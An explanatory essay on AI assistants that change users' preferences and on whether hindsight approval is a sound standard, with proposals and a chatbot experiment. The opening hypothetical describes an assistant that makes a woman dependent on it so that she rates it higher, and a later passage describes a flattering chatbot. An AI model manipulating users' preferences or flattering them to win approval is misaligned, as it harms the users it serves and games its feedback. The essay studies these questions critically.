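Suppose a woman values discussing her problems with friends at 6 and with an assistant at 4. One assistant encourages her to see her friends, and she later rates the arrangement at 6. Another gradually gets her used to its constant availability, until she values talking to friends at 3 and to the assistant at 8. She rates this arrangement at 8, with no regret or false beliefs. Training on hindsight ratings would favour the second assistant, although it left her worse off by her original preferences.

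Changing the date of the rating can't solve this, because the woman approves on every later date. Going back to her original preferences isn't an obvious answer either. A boy who finds classical music dull may come to love it through lessons he would have refused at the start, and few people would say his teacher wronged him.

Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that accepts only policies at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. The rule rejects the second assistant, which is worse than doing nothing by the woman's original preferences, but it also rejects the music lessons. Kanwal and Tran expect that it would often recommend doing nothing. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, which never overrules a choice, has a similar weakness. Neither method favors some of a person's preferences over others, so both settle few cases.

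Kanwal and Tran prefer to let the later self judge, within limits. In their proposal, a system must leave people content with how things went, judged by the preferences they end up with. It must not shift those preferences too far or too fast compared with how they would have developed otherwise, or make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large a shift to permit or which baseline to use, though they suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no help at all. They haven't tested the proposal.

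An experiment that Cheng and colleagues reanalysed shows that an assistant's manner can change how people use it. The experimenters randomly assigned 1,015 Americans to talk regularly for three weeks to a chatbot that flattered them, challenged them or did neither. About 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% of those to the challenging one asked it to interpret, judge or decide something for the user, compared with 4.4% for the balanced one. In the flattering group, the share also grew over the three weeks. Because the assignment was random, the difference in manner probably caused these changes in what people asked for, but the changes are small and don't show that people's values had changed.

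A developer could use the same method to estimate the baseline that Kanwal and Tran need. It would give a randomly chosen group of users a plainer version of the assistant for several months, leave the other users with the usual version, and compare what the two groups come to want. The comparison would measure how much the assistant had changed people's wants. Deciding how much change is too much would require a standard other than the users' approval, which the assistant may also have changed.
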